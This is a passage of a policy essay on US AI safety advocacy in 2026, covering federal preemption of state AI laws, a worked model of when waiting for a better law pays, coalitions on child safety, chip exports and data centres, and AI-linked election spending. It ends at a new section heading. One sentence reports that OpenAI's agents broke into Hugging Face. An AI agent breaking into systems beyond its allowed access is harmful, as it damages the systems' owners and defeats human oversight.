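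Congressional inaction also leaves federal AI policy to the president. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, which led the company to withdraw them from public use worldwide, then lifted the controls within weeks. Trahan complained that officials were deciding company by company who got access to new models, without any law or process (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and no state law could have supplied that process.

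Some prominent defenders of the states accept part of this. In November, the National Governors Association asked Congress to handle national and international risks and let states govern how AI is used in areas they already oversee, as PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports. Fiefia would similarly leave catastrophic risks that cross state borders to Washington. The governors and Fiefia oppose broad preemption, but the split they propose is close to the one in the July bill. Safety groups therefore can't assume that everyone who defended state power in 2025 will defend state frontier laws.

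Congress could create export rules, classified testing and an agency for frontier AI without preempting state laws such as SB 53. Arnold and Amdur therefore make a good argument for a federal law, but whether safety groups should accept preemption to get one depends on how likely it is to pass without preemption.

### When waiting pays

Suppose a safety group values the existing state laws at 1, a federal deal that preempts them at 1.5, and a better federal law later on at 3 (these numbers are invented). If the group refuses the deal and the better law never comes, it keeps the state laws. Refusing therefore has a higher expected value than accepting only if the better law has more than a 25% chance of passing.

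Write *p* for the chance of getting the better law. Refusing is then worth:

3*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*

Waiting is worth more than 1.5 only if *p* is above 25%. A group that thinks *p* is 40% should refuse, because waiting is worth 1.8, while a group that thinks it is 10% should accept, because waiting is worth 1.2.

Delay raises the figure. Suppose the values are yearly, and that a law can make a difference for only *T* more years, perhaps because AI systems will by then be too powerful or too widespread to control. The deal starts now and is worth 1.5 each year. If the better law comes, it arrives after *d* years, and the group has only the state laws until then. The chance it needs becomes:

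*p* > 0.25 × *T* ÷ (*T* − *d*)

| Years in which a law can still matter | Better law comes after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28% | 31% | 36% |
| 5 | 31% | 42% | 63% |
| 3 | 38% | 75% | Waiting can't win |

Waiting for a better law is reasonable for someone who expects ten more years in which a law could be useful, but someone who expects only three should be very reluctant to wait. This is awkward for the safety groups because the people most worried about fast AI progress have the most reason to accept an imperfect law now.

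Waiting is also riskier if the state laws might disappear anyway. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Congress or the courts will strike them down and leave nothing in their place. Ignoring delay, the better law would need a 30% chance of passing, rather than 25%, to make waiting worthwhile. The White House's success in Utah suggests that at least future state laws are at risk.

This calculation assumes the deal is worth 1.5. If it is worth 2, refusing makes sense only if the better law has more than a 50% chance of passing. If it is worth less than 1, as Bullock judged the June draft to be, refusing is right even if no better law ever passes. People who disagree about the deal may therefore agree about what Congress will probably do and differ only over how much damage preemption would do.

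The group also has to ask whether its support would make the deal happen. Suppose it puts the chance of a better law at 20%, so that waiting is worth 1.4 and the deal is worth 0.1 more. If its backing gave the deal only a 10% chance of passing, the expected gain would be 0.01. Losing even a little of its allies' trust would outweigh that. Leicht concedes that the June draft was unlikely to pass, which is therefore a strong argument against having endorsed it.

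The same point counts against the advertisements. A group gains little from attacking a bill that will fail anyway, unless the attack improves the next version or discourages other legislators from offering similar terms. ARI could have published Carson's objections without the hymn and the headlines, and kept its place in the coalition. Whether the ads were worthwhile depends on how much they contributed to what Trahan did next.

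### Did the November outline vindicate waiting?

On 19 November, two weeks after the Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan released the outline that turned section 9(b) into a minimum standard that states could exceed. Politico reported that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits and disclosure when companies use AI to help build new AI systems with little human involvement.

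| | June draft | July bill | November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws it would displace | Laws specifically about developing AI models | Developers' duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Only laws less protective than the federal one |
| How long | Three years | No end date | No bill text yet |
| Checks on the largest developers | Audits twice a year | A yearly audit and continuing outside assessment | Adds audits of AI systems that build other AI systems |
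| Republican co-author | Obernolte | Obernolte | None yet |

The groups who refused in June were right that the terms could improve. A group that had accepted the three-year freeze would have been defending it five months later, while its Democratic author switched to a federal floor, which states could exceed. Representative Ted Lieu of California, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair in November, also said he would reject a federal ceiling and is drafting his own testing and auditing bill with a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

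It is harder to say how much of the improvement the groups caused. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, which made strong rules easier to defend. After the election, Trahan no longer needed Republican votes to pass a bill in the House. The groups could reasonably have expected the midterms to produce a more favorable House, but their ads didn't determine the size of the majority.

Constructive criticism may have achieved as much as the campaign. Trahan's office credits seven weeks of feedback for the July changes and singles out Public Knowledge, which had opposed the draft without running ads against her. But her office has an obvious reason to credit polite critics over hostile ones. Trahan may also have listened to Public Knowledge more closely because Massachusetts voters were calling her office.

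Trahan's case doesn't bear out Leicht's worry about lawmakers. She didn't abandon AI safety after the ads, and she moved towards the people who had attacked her. But she was already committed after months of work. Leicht is worried about legislators who never start, and they wouldn't appear in any record.

The better offer has not become law. The July bill never got beyond committee, and its replacement will still need some Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. WLRN reports that in September Trump called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax."

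The floor may make those votes harder to get. The June draft offered companies and Republicans preemption in return for the audits, and Trahan has now withdrawn most of it. According to Keith, Matt Schruers of the technology trade association CCIA told a panel on 1 December that the goal was a harmonised national approach, not preemption itself. A floor would achieve that only if states chose not to go further. CCIA's members might accept a floor if they thought it was strict enough to satisfy most states, but a standard that strict would attract its own opposition.

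A federal floor also poses a drafting problem, because someone has to decide whether a state law is more protective than the federal one. New York's rule looks stronger because it requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while the June draft allowed 15 days. But if the federal law covered more kinds of incident, a company could argue that the state law was weaker overall. Until Trahan publishes the text, nobody can say whether courts would compare the laws clause by clause or as a whole.

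The outline meets the September letter's demand for a floor, and the bill already required audits. But the outline may not meet the letter's demand that government set the standards. The July bill lets a new Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, but ARI objected that developers would still decide whether a risky model's benefits outweigh its dangers. None of the changes Politico reported would take that decision away from developers.

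The November outline is evidence that a law worth 3 in the invented example can find a sponsor, but it is much weaker evidence that such a law can pass. The groups have lost little so far by refusing the June draft, because Congress was unlikely to pass it in 2026 anyway. They will lose much more if Senate Republicans offer a strong law with a ceiling in 2027 and the groups refuse that too, holding out for a floor that can't get 60 votes.

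The groups were right to reject the June draft, whose preemption was broad and would have begun before the federal audits did. Refusing any preemption at all is harder to justify, especially for groups that expect dangerous AI within a few years. They could reasonably give up the three state laws for a clearly stronger federal law, provided that the state laws stayed in force until the federal auditors were working and that states regained their powers if Congress let the federal rules lapse. A safety group could defend those terms to its child-safety allies because their own laws would survive, but it would first have to persuade them to reconsider the third condition of the September letter.

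## Should safety groups back other AI causes, such as child safety, chip exports and data centres?

Many more voters and legislators care about children, China and electricity bills than about catastrophic risk from AI. A safety group with a narrow agenda works only on catastrophic risk, while one with a broad agenda also works on some other AI legislation, either because it cares about those issues or because it hopes the work will help its main cause. MIRI has one of the narrowest agendas in the field and ARI has one of the broadest.

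### What a broader agenda gains

A broad agenda brings a group different kinds of allies, and congressional committees seem to value that variety. The political scientist Geoffrey Lorenz examined the positions organisations took on more than 4,700 bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014. Committees were more likely to consider a bill when its backers came from many different industries and causes. Large coalitions of similar groups didn't have this advantage, nor did coalitions that gave a lot of money to campaigns. Lorenz argues that committee chairs don't want to waste time on bills that can't pass, and that varied support is a sign that a bill can pass.

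The link between varied backers and a bill's prospects was stronger when different parties controlled different parts of the government, as they will from January 2027. In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, Lorenz argues that divided government in a polarised period changes the kind of support a bill needs. A frontier AI bill backed by a parents' group, a union and one safety group might therefore do better than one backed by five safety groups. But these are correlations, and a bill that already has good prospects may attract more varied backers.

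Working on several AI issues also gives a group more chances to help a legislator's office. A staffer who needs a chatbot bill checked this week can't get that help from a group that only discusses loss of control. If a group does help her, she has some evidence about its judgement before it brings her a bill on frontier AI. *Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress* (2013) proposes that legislators and staff save effort by judging how credible a coalition seems instead of examining its claims. To the extent that they do, a group's work on one bill will affect how they treat the next one it brings them.

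Some proposals reduce AI risk and also serve a goal that officials already have. Whittlestone, who advises the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, gives three examples in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*: using AI to speed up vaccine development, improving governments' ability to track what AI can do, and preparing for AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure. She insists that the benefit to officials be real, and opposes selling a safety policy by pretending it will achieve something else.

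### What it costs

The simplest drawback of backing other AI causes is that it takes staff time. Suppose a group moves a fifth of the time it spends on a frontier AI bill to other causes, and the bill's chance of passing is proportional to the time spent on it. The new allies and goodwill would then have to make each remaining hour 25% more effective to keep the bill's chances the same. If the group moved half the time, each remaining hour would have to become twice as effective.

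Different committees also handle these issues. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, while chip exports belong mainly to Foreign Affairs in the House and Banking in the Senate. A group that works on both has to get to know more members and staff, and will probably know each of them less well.

Partners also expect something in return. Leicht, in *A Coalition For The Future*, worries that AI politics will absorb safety advocates into a general pro-regulation bloc. In another essay from October 2025, Leicht argues that populist politicians who have adopted safety proposals did so incidentally and might behave quite differently in power. A group that had helped elect or promote them couldn't easily undo that help.

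Third, safety groups that back other causes can look opportunistic. In *The Real Sycophancy Problem*, Leicht criticised AI policy groups that rewrote their pitches for Republicans after Donald Trump's re-election. Groups that had argued for regulation in left-of-centre terms for years began promising to "beat China" and secure American leadership. Leicht thinks that experienced political staff see through this, and that a group they once took for a neutral expert then looks like a clumsy political operator.

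He expected Democrats to notice too. In May 2025 he thought that Republicans might well lose the midterms and that groups would then have to approach Democrats after years of praising Republican goals. In his worst case, a group fails to influence Republicans but sounds so right-wing that Democrats also reject it. He also warned that groups would start to discard ideas merely because the current Congress disliked them.

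Democrats did win both houses in November 2026, but there is little sign so far of the backlash Leicht feared. Crowell & Moring list frontier AI proposals from Democrats across the party, including Mark Warner and Maria Cantwell in the Senate and Ro Khanna and Ted Lieu in the House. Democrats could still take up the subject while avoiding particular advocates who had courted Republicans.

Leicht criticises safety groups more for borrowing other camps' language than for backing a range of causes. He says groups whose concerns really do match Republican priorities, such as those that have long worried about Chinese competition, should make the most of it. By his reasoning, a group that has worked on chip security for years can lobby for export controls without looking opportunistic, but one that takes up the subject only when a China hawk becomes committee chair can't.

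Leicht has also suggested that the field could be broad without each group being broad. In February 2025, he proposed "unbundling" the safety pitch so that a more varied set of organisations could take more risks and the field would be less vulnerable to a political shift. This avoids most of the problems of dilution, although lawmakers who see all the groups as one movement may still hear conflicting messages.

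### Child safety and companion chatbots

In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, a bill by Senator Steve Padilla on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. It requires companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are talking to an AI. That month he also vetoed AB 1064, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, which would have kept children away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or sexual conversations. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, co-sponsored the vetoed bill, and OpenAI's lobbyists opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*.

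Common Sense Media then filed a ballot measure with similar provisions. OpenAI filed a rival measure that mostly repeated SB 243, and critics called it a manipulative attempt to block stronger rules (Jefferson Public Radio, *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids*, 2026). On 9 January 2026 the two organisations announced that they had merged their measures. Common Sense Media (2026) called the merged measure the most comprehensive youth AI safety effort in the country.

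The joint measure would have required companies to estimate users' ages, stop chatbots from simulating romance with children and submit to independent audits for child-safety risks. To get the deal, Common Sense Media gave up its proposed bans on smartphones in schools and on children using chatbots capable of sexual conversation. Padilla welcomed the agreement but preferred to leave the subject to legislators. A critic quoted by LAist pointed out that once voters approved the measure, changing it would take a two-thirds vote of the legislature, which could make it hard to respond to new dangers.

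On 10 September Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI. The company publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots* reports that the law is the first in the US to require independent child-safety audits and yearly risk assessments from chatbot companies. Forlini's *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (2026) treats OpenAI's part in negotiating the law as a change in how the company handles state rules.

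Among the frontier safety groups, Encode has gone furthest in backing other AI causes. It works with bereaved mothers and, together with the Secure AI Project, lobbied for a Nebraska bill that would require chatbot companies to publish safety plans. The bill applies the safety groups' usual request to a product legislators already worry about, so the two groups could draw on what they had learned from SB 53. ARI covers present-day harms as a matter of policy. MIRI and ControlAI, by contrast, have limited their public demands to superintelligence.

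The best reason for safety groups to back child safety is that the two causes share methods. An auditor who tests whether a chatbot encourages self-harm learns something about testing AI models, and a legislator who has voted for one kind of AI audit may find the next kind less strange. OpenAI agreed to child safety audits in January 2026 and by May had endorsed audits of frontier models in Illinois. Nobody has shown that the first decision led to the second, but after agreeing to the first audits, it was harder for the company to argue that outside audits were unworkable.

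Safety groups also have good reasons to stay out of child safety debates. Chatbot bills involve questions about free speech and adolescent psychology that few people in frontier safety have studied. Leicht fears that politicians will use harm to children to pass "solve-nothing" policies that exploit grief. Safety groups can misuse the subject too, as ARI did when its advertisement against Lori Trahan used headlines about a suicide in a fight over federal preemption.

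Partners can also make their own deals. Common Sense Media fought OpenAI over AB 1064, and three months after the bill was vetoed the two were campaigning together. The compromise may have been good for children, but a safety group that had joined the fight mainly to build an alliance against OpenAI would have lost that alliance.

### Chip exports

Developers train the most capable AI models on specialised chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. Export controls limit which chips companies may sell to China. Many members of Congress support the controls for military and economic reasons. Some safety groups also want to limit how many developers can build dangerous systems and to help governments know where large numbers of chips are.

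In 2025 the Senate put the GAIN AI Act into its version of the annual defence bill. The act would have made chip companies offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. ARI supported it and Nvidia opposed it. Congress left it out of the final bill that December, the same month the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

Supporters of controls tried again with the defence bill for fiscal 2027. By mid-July 2026 lawmakers had moved to include three measures, which the Chinese government denounced as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*:

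- The AI OVERWATCH Act, in its latest version, would bar Chinese customers for good from buying the most powerful chips or using them remotely.
- The Chip Security Act would require security mechanisms in exported chips, so that companies and officials could find out if someone had diverted them.
- The MATCH Act would tighten limits on chipmaking equipment and press allied countries to adopt similar ones.

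By October the House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The two chambers still had to agree on the final text. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers circulated revised chip provisions in November, including some from a fourth bill, the BLADE Act. The Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions. None of these restrictions had become law by 1 December.

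Lau and colleagues attribute much of this momentum to a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who resigned in November and returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied the board. The Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee also released records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped as of May. The summer's incidents had little to do with the momentum. Groups that already understood the details of export licensing could help an angry senator within days.

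ARI, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the registrant in Dover, Delaware, had all done that preparation. The registrant's spring lobbying report lists many chip export bills next to its work on superintelligence. Working on chip exports puts all three groups on the same side as Republicans who want to outcompete China and may have no interest in audits of American developers.

One argument against the bills is that export controls can unintentionally encourage foreign alternatives to American products. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the bills with a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign companies responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American controls. He says Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first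 half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, and blames earlier controls for encouraging Chinese alternatives.

The satellite example is a fair warning, but the evidence that export controls caused Huawei's growth is weak, because China would have had reasons to build up its own chip industry under any American policy. A safety group may also accept lost sales in order to slow dangerous development, whereas the former congressman is mainly concerned with which country wins the AI race.

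The main risk for safety groups is that their allies on chip controls have different aims. Arguments about beating China can justify faster AI development as well as chip controls. Leicht notes that AI policy groups spent months talking about winning the race, and the administration then used the same language when it scrapped Biden's limits on chip exports to other countries. A group that wants a treaty with China has even more reason to avoid this language. But a treaty would also require some way to locate chips, so such a group could support the Chip Security Act's tracking provisions and publicly give that as its reason.

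### Data centres

Voters in ten states decided 41 local data-centre measures in November 2026 and went against the industry in 40 of them, according to Gage. Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Local votes earlier in the year had gone the same way. In April, Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted by about two to one to restrict future projects. Katzenberger (2026) calls this the first referendum of its kind in *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*. Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, then banned data centres permanently with 88% of the vote, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

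State legislators have considered going further, with bills in at least 11 states in the spring to pause new data centre construction, according to Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026). The Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from higher electricity costs caused by data centres.

Few of these voters were thinking about loss of control. Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Opponents Trying to Use the Ballot* reports that people were gathering signatures because of electricity prices, water use, noise and air pollution. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice, but the question combined the two, so the result doesn't show how many had frontier models in mind.

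Gage describes the data-centre fight as one between populists of the left and right and technology investors, and doesn't put safety groups on either side. The September letter's minimum terms don't mention data centres. Whether a safety group should support a moratorium on building them depends largely on whether it thinks a slower AI industry would be safer. Leicht says that people who believe this have reason to prefer broadly anti-AI politicians, though he doesn't believe it himself. Given its position, MIRI would probably welcome anything that slows development, while a group that mainly wants audits would gain almost nothing from a moratorium.

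Local bans on data centres are a poor tool even for a group that wants to slow AI development. A company refused permission in Ohio can build in Texas, or it can build abroad, where American regulators would have less control over how the data centre is used. If the bans did make computing power scarce, companies could cut back on services for ordinary customers to keep their largest training runs going. A national pause on data centre construction would be harder to avoid, but it still wouldn't directly restrict dangerous models.

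A safety group also has little expertise on water to offer a town council. If its staff testified about aquifers when their main worry was extinction, they would be doing what Whittlestone warns against, and the other side's lawyers would point it out. They could honestly offer something narrower, such as SB 1047's provision requiring companies that rent out large computing clusters to check what their biggest customers meant to train. A legislator already writing a data-centre bill might accept such a clause from people who understand the subject.

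Some politicians combine opposition to data centres with concern about AI safety. William Lawrence, a Democrat newly elected to the House from Michigan, campaigned against local data centres and called for a pause in AI development. An alliance with him could be valuable to a group that wants a pause, but it could undermine a group's efforts to persuade senators that it is not against the technology.

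### Does concern about one AI risk crowd out another?

In three experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, reading headlines about AI catastrophe did not make people less worried about the harms AI is already causing. This counts against the long-standing criticism that safety groups' talk of extinction takes attention away from those harms. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, that June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines on one theme, or none, then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were and how much they would matter.

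Headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, ratings of its capacity to cause present harms also rose slightly. In the second, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment, so the earlier one was probably due to chance.

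The experiments measured opinions immediately after participants had read for a few minutes. They tested whether reading about catastrophe reduces concern about present harms, but not whether child-safety campaigns reduce concern about catastrophe. Research on climate opinion covers a longer period. The psychologist Elke Weber proposed in the 1990s that people have a "finite pool of worry", so a new worry displaces an old one, and some studies found that concern about climate change fell after the 2008 recession.

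COVID-19 provided a much larger test. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, when lockdown was still fairly strict. Of four measures of how serious they thought climate change was, three didn't change significantly and the fourth fell by only 0.1 on a five-point scale. But the share of British tweets mentioning "climate" fell by more than half.

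*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino, Weber and colleagues, 2023) also found that people in the United States, Italy and China paid less attention to climate change during the pandemic but didn't worry about it less. By contrast, *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* found that people saw air pollution as less of a health risk in 2022 than before the pandemic. It surveyed different people at each date, though, and switched from in-person interviews to online surveys.

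Safety groups can therefore probably campaign on chatbots without making voters less afraid of catastrophe, but the two issues still compete for legislators' time. A senator who worries equally about both may have time for a hearing on only one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

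Lewallen (2024) explains in *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress* that Congress has to narrow its attention to one issue at a time to decide anything. He measured disagreement in committees by counting the separate "views" members attached to committee reports. When an issue caused more conflict at the point of decision, members attached more of these views to reports on it. The effect was short-lived, and clearest for the environment, science and technology, and international affairs.

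Lewallen suggests that committee chairs may respond to conflict by taking up disputes they had avoided. If so, a fight over chips could bring other AI disputes onto the agenda rather than push them off. But he studied broad policy areas, so his results can't show whether frontier safety would be among those disputes.

In a group's daily work, it matters who raises the other cause. If parents are already calling a senator's office about chatbots, her staff will spend time on chatbots anyway, so helping them takes nothing away from frontier AI. If the group itself brings up chatbots in its only meeting of the year, it has less time for its main request. A group with half an hour should spend it on frontier rules, and offer help with chatbots or chips when the office calls about them.

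## Does election spending add to safety groups' credibility or drain it?

A legislator may believe everything a safety group tells her about AI and still vote against its bill because she expects the industry's allies to spend millions to defeat her. In 2026, donors who favour AI regulation spent heavily on elections to change that expectation. Their spending can earn gratitude and access, but it doesn't make a group's claims about AI more accurate, and it gives lawmakers new reasons to wonder about the group's motives.

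### What the money is for

Donors hope to put allies in Congress, frighten opponents and show other legislators that they can vote for regulation and keep their seats. Adam Kovacevich, head of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thinks such spending is partly about "sending a signal to other politicians" (Rogelberg 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

The signal matters because no network can afford to attack everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network can pay for serious attacks on five of the 100 legislators who have annoyed it, and that each attack lowers the target's chance of re-election by ten percentage points. Averaged across all 100, the chance of re-election falls by half a point, which is too little to decide most of the legislators' votes on bills. The network therefore needs a famous defeat to make legislators overestimate the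 danger.

By 2024, Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, had built a reputation that made lawmakers fear it. But fear, like trust, changes with evidence. In 2026, crypto groups spent more than $64 million trying to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, and he won. White (2026) concludes in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that lawmakers now have much less reason to be scared.

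Supporters of regulation have to convince nervous legislators that somebody will help them if the industry attacks. Whether legislators believe this also depends on a few well-known cases, and the best-known one of 2026 ended in defeat.

### Who spent, and how much

Leading the Future, the industry's network, started in August 2025. Andreessen and Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and the Brockmans gave another $25 million. It supports Democrats through a super PAC called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes a Think Big ad that praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, for fighting "MAGA". Another ad referred to Chris Gober, a Texas Republican whom American Mission supported, as a "MAGA warrior".

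Two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to support candidates who want stricter AI rules. It has one arm for Democrats, Jobs and Democracy, and one for Republicans, Defending Our Values. Anthropic gave the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, $20 million in February and another $20 million in July, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026). Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the gifts on elections, but the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to a Public First super PAC.

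The AI populists have two groups of their own. Guardrails Alliance gets money from AI-industry employees and teachers' unions. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy lead Tomorrow Together. Gage describes the populists' approach as punishment. They want to make taking the industry's money so politically damaging that candidates refuse it.

Published totals for all this spending differ widely:

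| Count | Leading the Future and allies | Public First and other pro-regulation groups |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer tracker, early April 2026 | $8.2 million | $3.6 million |
| Transformer tracker, 6 November 2026 | $27.9 million | $44.4 million |
| Totals reported after the election | At least $54 million | More than $63 million for Public First alone, by its own count |

The first two rows come from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which uses Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings to count independent expenditures, meaning money a committee itself spends for or against candidates. The last row comes from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Wider totals like those in the last row can also include transfers, overheads and issue advertising. For example, Public First transferred $3 million to another committee supporting Scott Wiener,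 according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

Leading the Future's totals can easily mislead. Filings show that its main committee had received about $76 million by 14 October and paid out $52 million. But $47 million of that went to other committees, so adding those committees' advertising to the $52 million counts the same money twice. The network had announced in the spring that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Gifts to its nonprofit and unpaid pledges might explain some of the difference between that figure and the $76 million. The Brockmans, for instance, backed out of giving a second $25 million.

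All the November totals are provisional because super PACs had until 3 December to report their donors, transfers and remaining cash for the last weeks of the campaign. Those reports are unlikely to reverse the tracker's main finding, which is that the industry's side went from outspending supporters of regulation by more than two to one in April to being about 40% behind by November. Safety advocates can still say that AI companies spend more on lobbying, but not that the industry's side spends more on candidates.

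### The New York primary

Alex Bores, co-author of New York's RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for the state's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future named him as its first target. On 23 June he lost to Micah Lasher, another member of the state Assembly, with about 35% of the vote to Lasher's 39% after 85% of votes were counted, according to HR NEWS (2026).

Bores had far more AI money behind him than against him. Leading the Future spent roughly $8 million against him, while estimates of spending for him range from $13 million to $19 million, partly because some include only Public First's committees and others add smaller groups. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two main networks together spent $21.3 million on Bores, out of $50.7 million on all primaries.

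Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted, but his defeat probably didn't convey the lesson the group intended. His opponent, Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and had the backing of the governor, the retiring congressman and a super PAC supported by Michael Bloomberg, which spent $10 million on him. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). Calvin was hardly neutral, but Dean Ball, a critic of SB 1047, reached a similar view. In an article that Encode reproduces, Ball suggests it wouldn't be crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have supported Bores, since Lasher favours a moratorium on data centres.

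Polls can't show how much the ads mattered. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reports that in March each network gave the publication a poll that suggested its own side was making headway.

Public First's side also got little for its money. It spent at least $13 million on a choice between two Democrats who would probably cast similar votes on AI. Bores knew the subject much better, and a member who can explain an audit clause to colleagues is more useful than one who only votes for it. But Lasher won, and he owed the safety groups nothing. On election night he told the "two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either. He had put Anthropic, whose gift wasn't supposed to be used in elections, in the same category as the people who had attacked Bores.

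### November and the Democratic wave

Ten of the 17 congressional candidates Public First supported won. Two of the winners had each written a state AI law: Scott Wiener in San Francisco and Manny Rutinel, who unseated a Republican in Colorado's 8th district. Two other Democrats, Brian Poindexter in Ohio and Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania, also won. Of the Republicans Public First supported, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer in Texas, Rhett Marques in Alabama and Scott Singer in Florida lost.

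Leading the Future had a better win rate, with 41 of 48 and two races still undecided in the same count, but mainly because it chose safe seats. Its largest bet on a competitive general election was Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost even though its network had spent $3.2 million to $4.8 million on her, depending on the count. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

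The populist groups claimed a perfect record. All six of Tomorrow Together's targets lost, as did all five of Guardrails Alliance's. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio is on both lists, so ten people lost in total.

Nine of those ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. The exception was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat. Someone who had never heard of AI super PACs and guessed that every Republican target would lose would have been right about all nine. The same guess would have been right about eight of the nine Public First candidates named above, and wrong only about Ricketts.

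Voters also had many other reasons to turn against the president's party. The Straits Times' *US midterms* points to the cost of living and the war in Iran. Republican spending of every kind had poor results. The Senate Leadership Fund, the party's main Senate super PAC, spent more than $558 million, and its candidates lost all five of its top races. The wins of the Democrats Public First backed and the losses of its Republicans are therefore weak evidence of what its money achieved.

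The dates of the payments make the November results even less informative. Gage lists Laurie Buckhout of North Carolina among three competitive general-election races that Leading the Future lost, but Transformer's tracker dates the network's $509,067 for Buckhout to 11 February, before her primary. Public First's payments for De La Cruz and Mealer also date from February, and the group spent nothing on general elections until late October. Much of the money therefore went towards primaries, which most of the candidates won. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, CNBC reported. That record also overstates the spending's effect, because both networks often backed favourites.

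Primaries are still a better place than general elections to look for an effect of spending, since a national swing between parties can't explain who wins them. Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs House Democrats' AI commission, narrowly beat a progressive challenger in North Carolina in March. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that a Public First super PAC spent more than $1.6 million on her, and the tracker's entries add up to the same figure. The money could have decided a race that close, but a single race is weak evidence of a general effect.

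Rutinel's and Wiener's victories are useful to safety groups whatever caused them. A legislator who fears that sponsoring an AI law will end her career can now point to two sponsors who then won higher office. Rutinel's win is more reassuring because Wiener's seat was safely Democratic, while Rutinel made his AI record central to his campaign and took a seat from the other party. But he had a strong national swing behind him, so his win may reassure cautious Republicans less.

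### Money from a company that Congress would regulate

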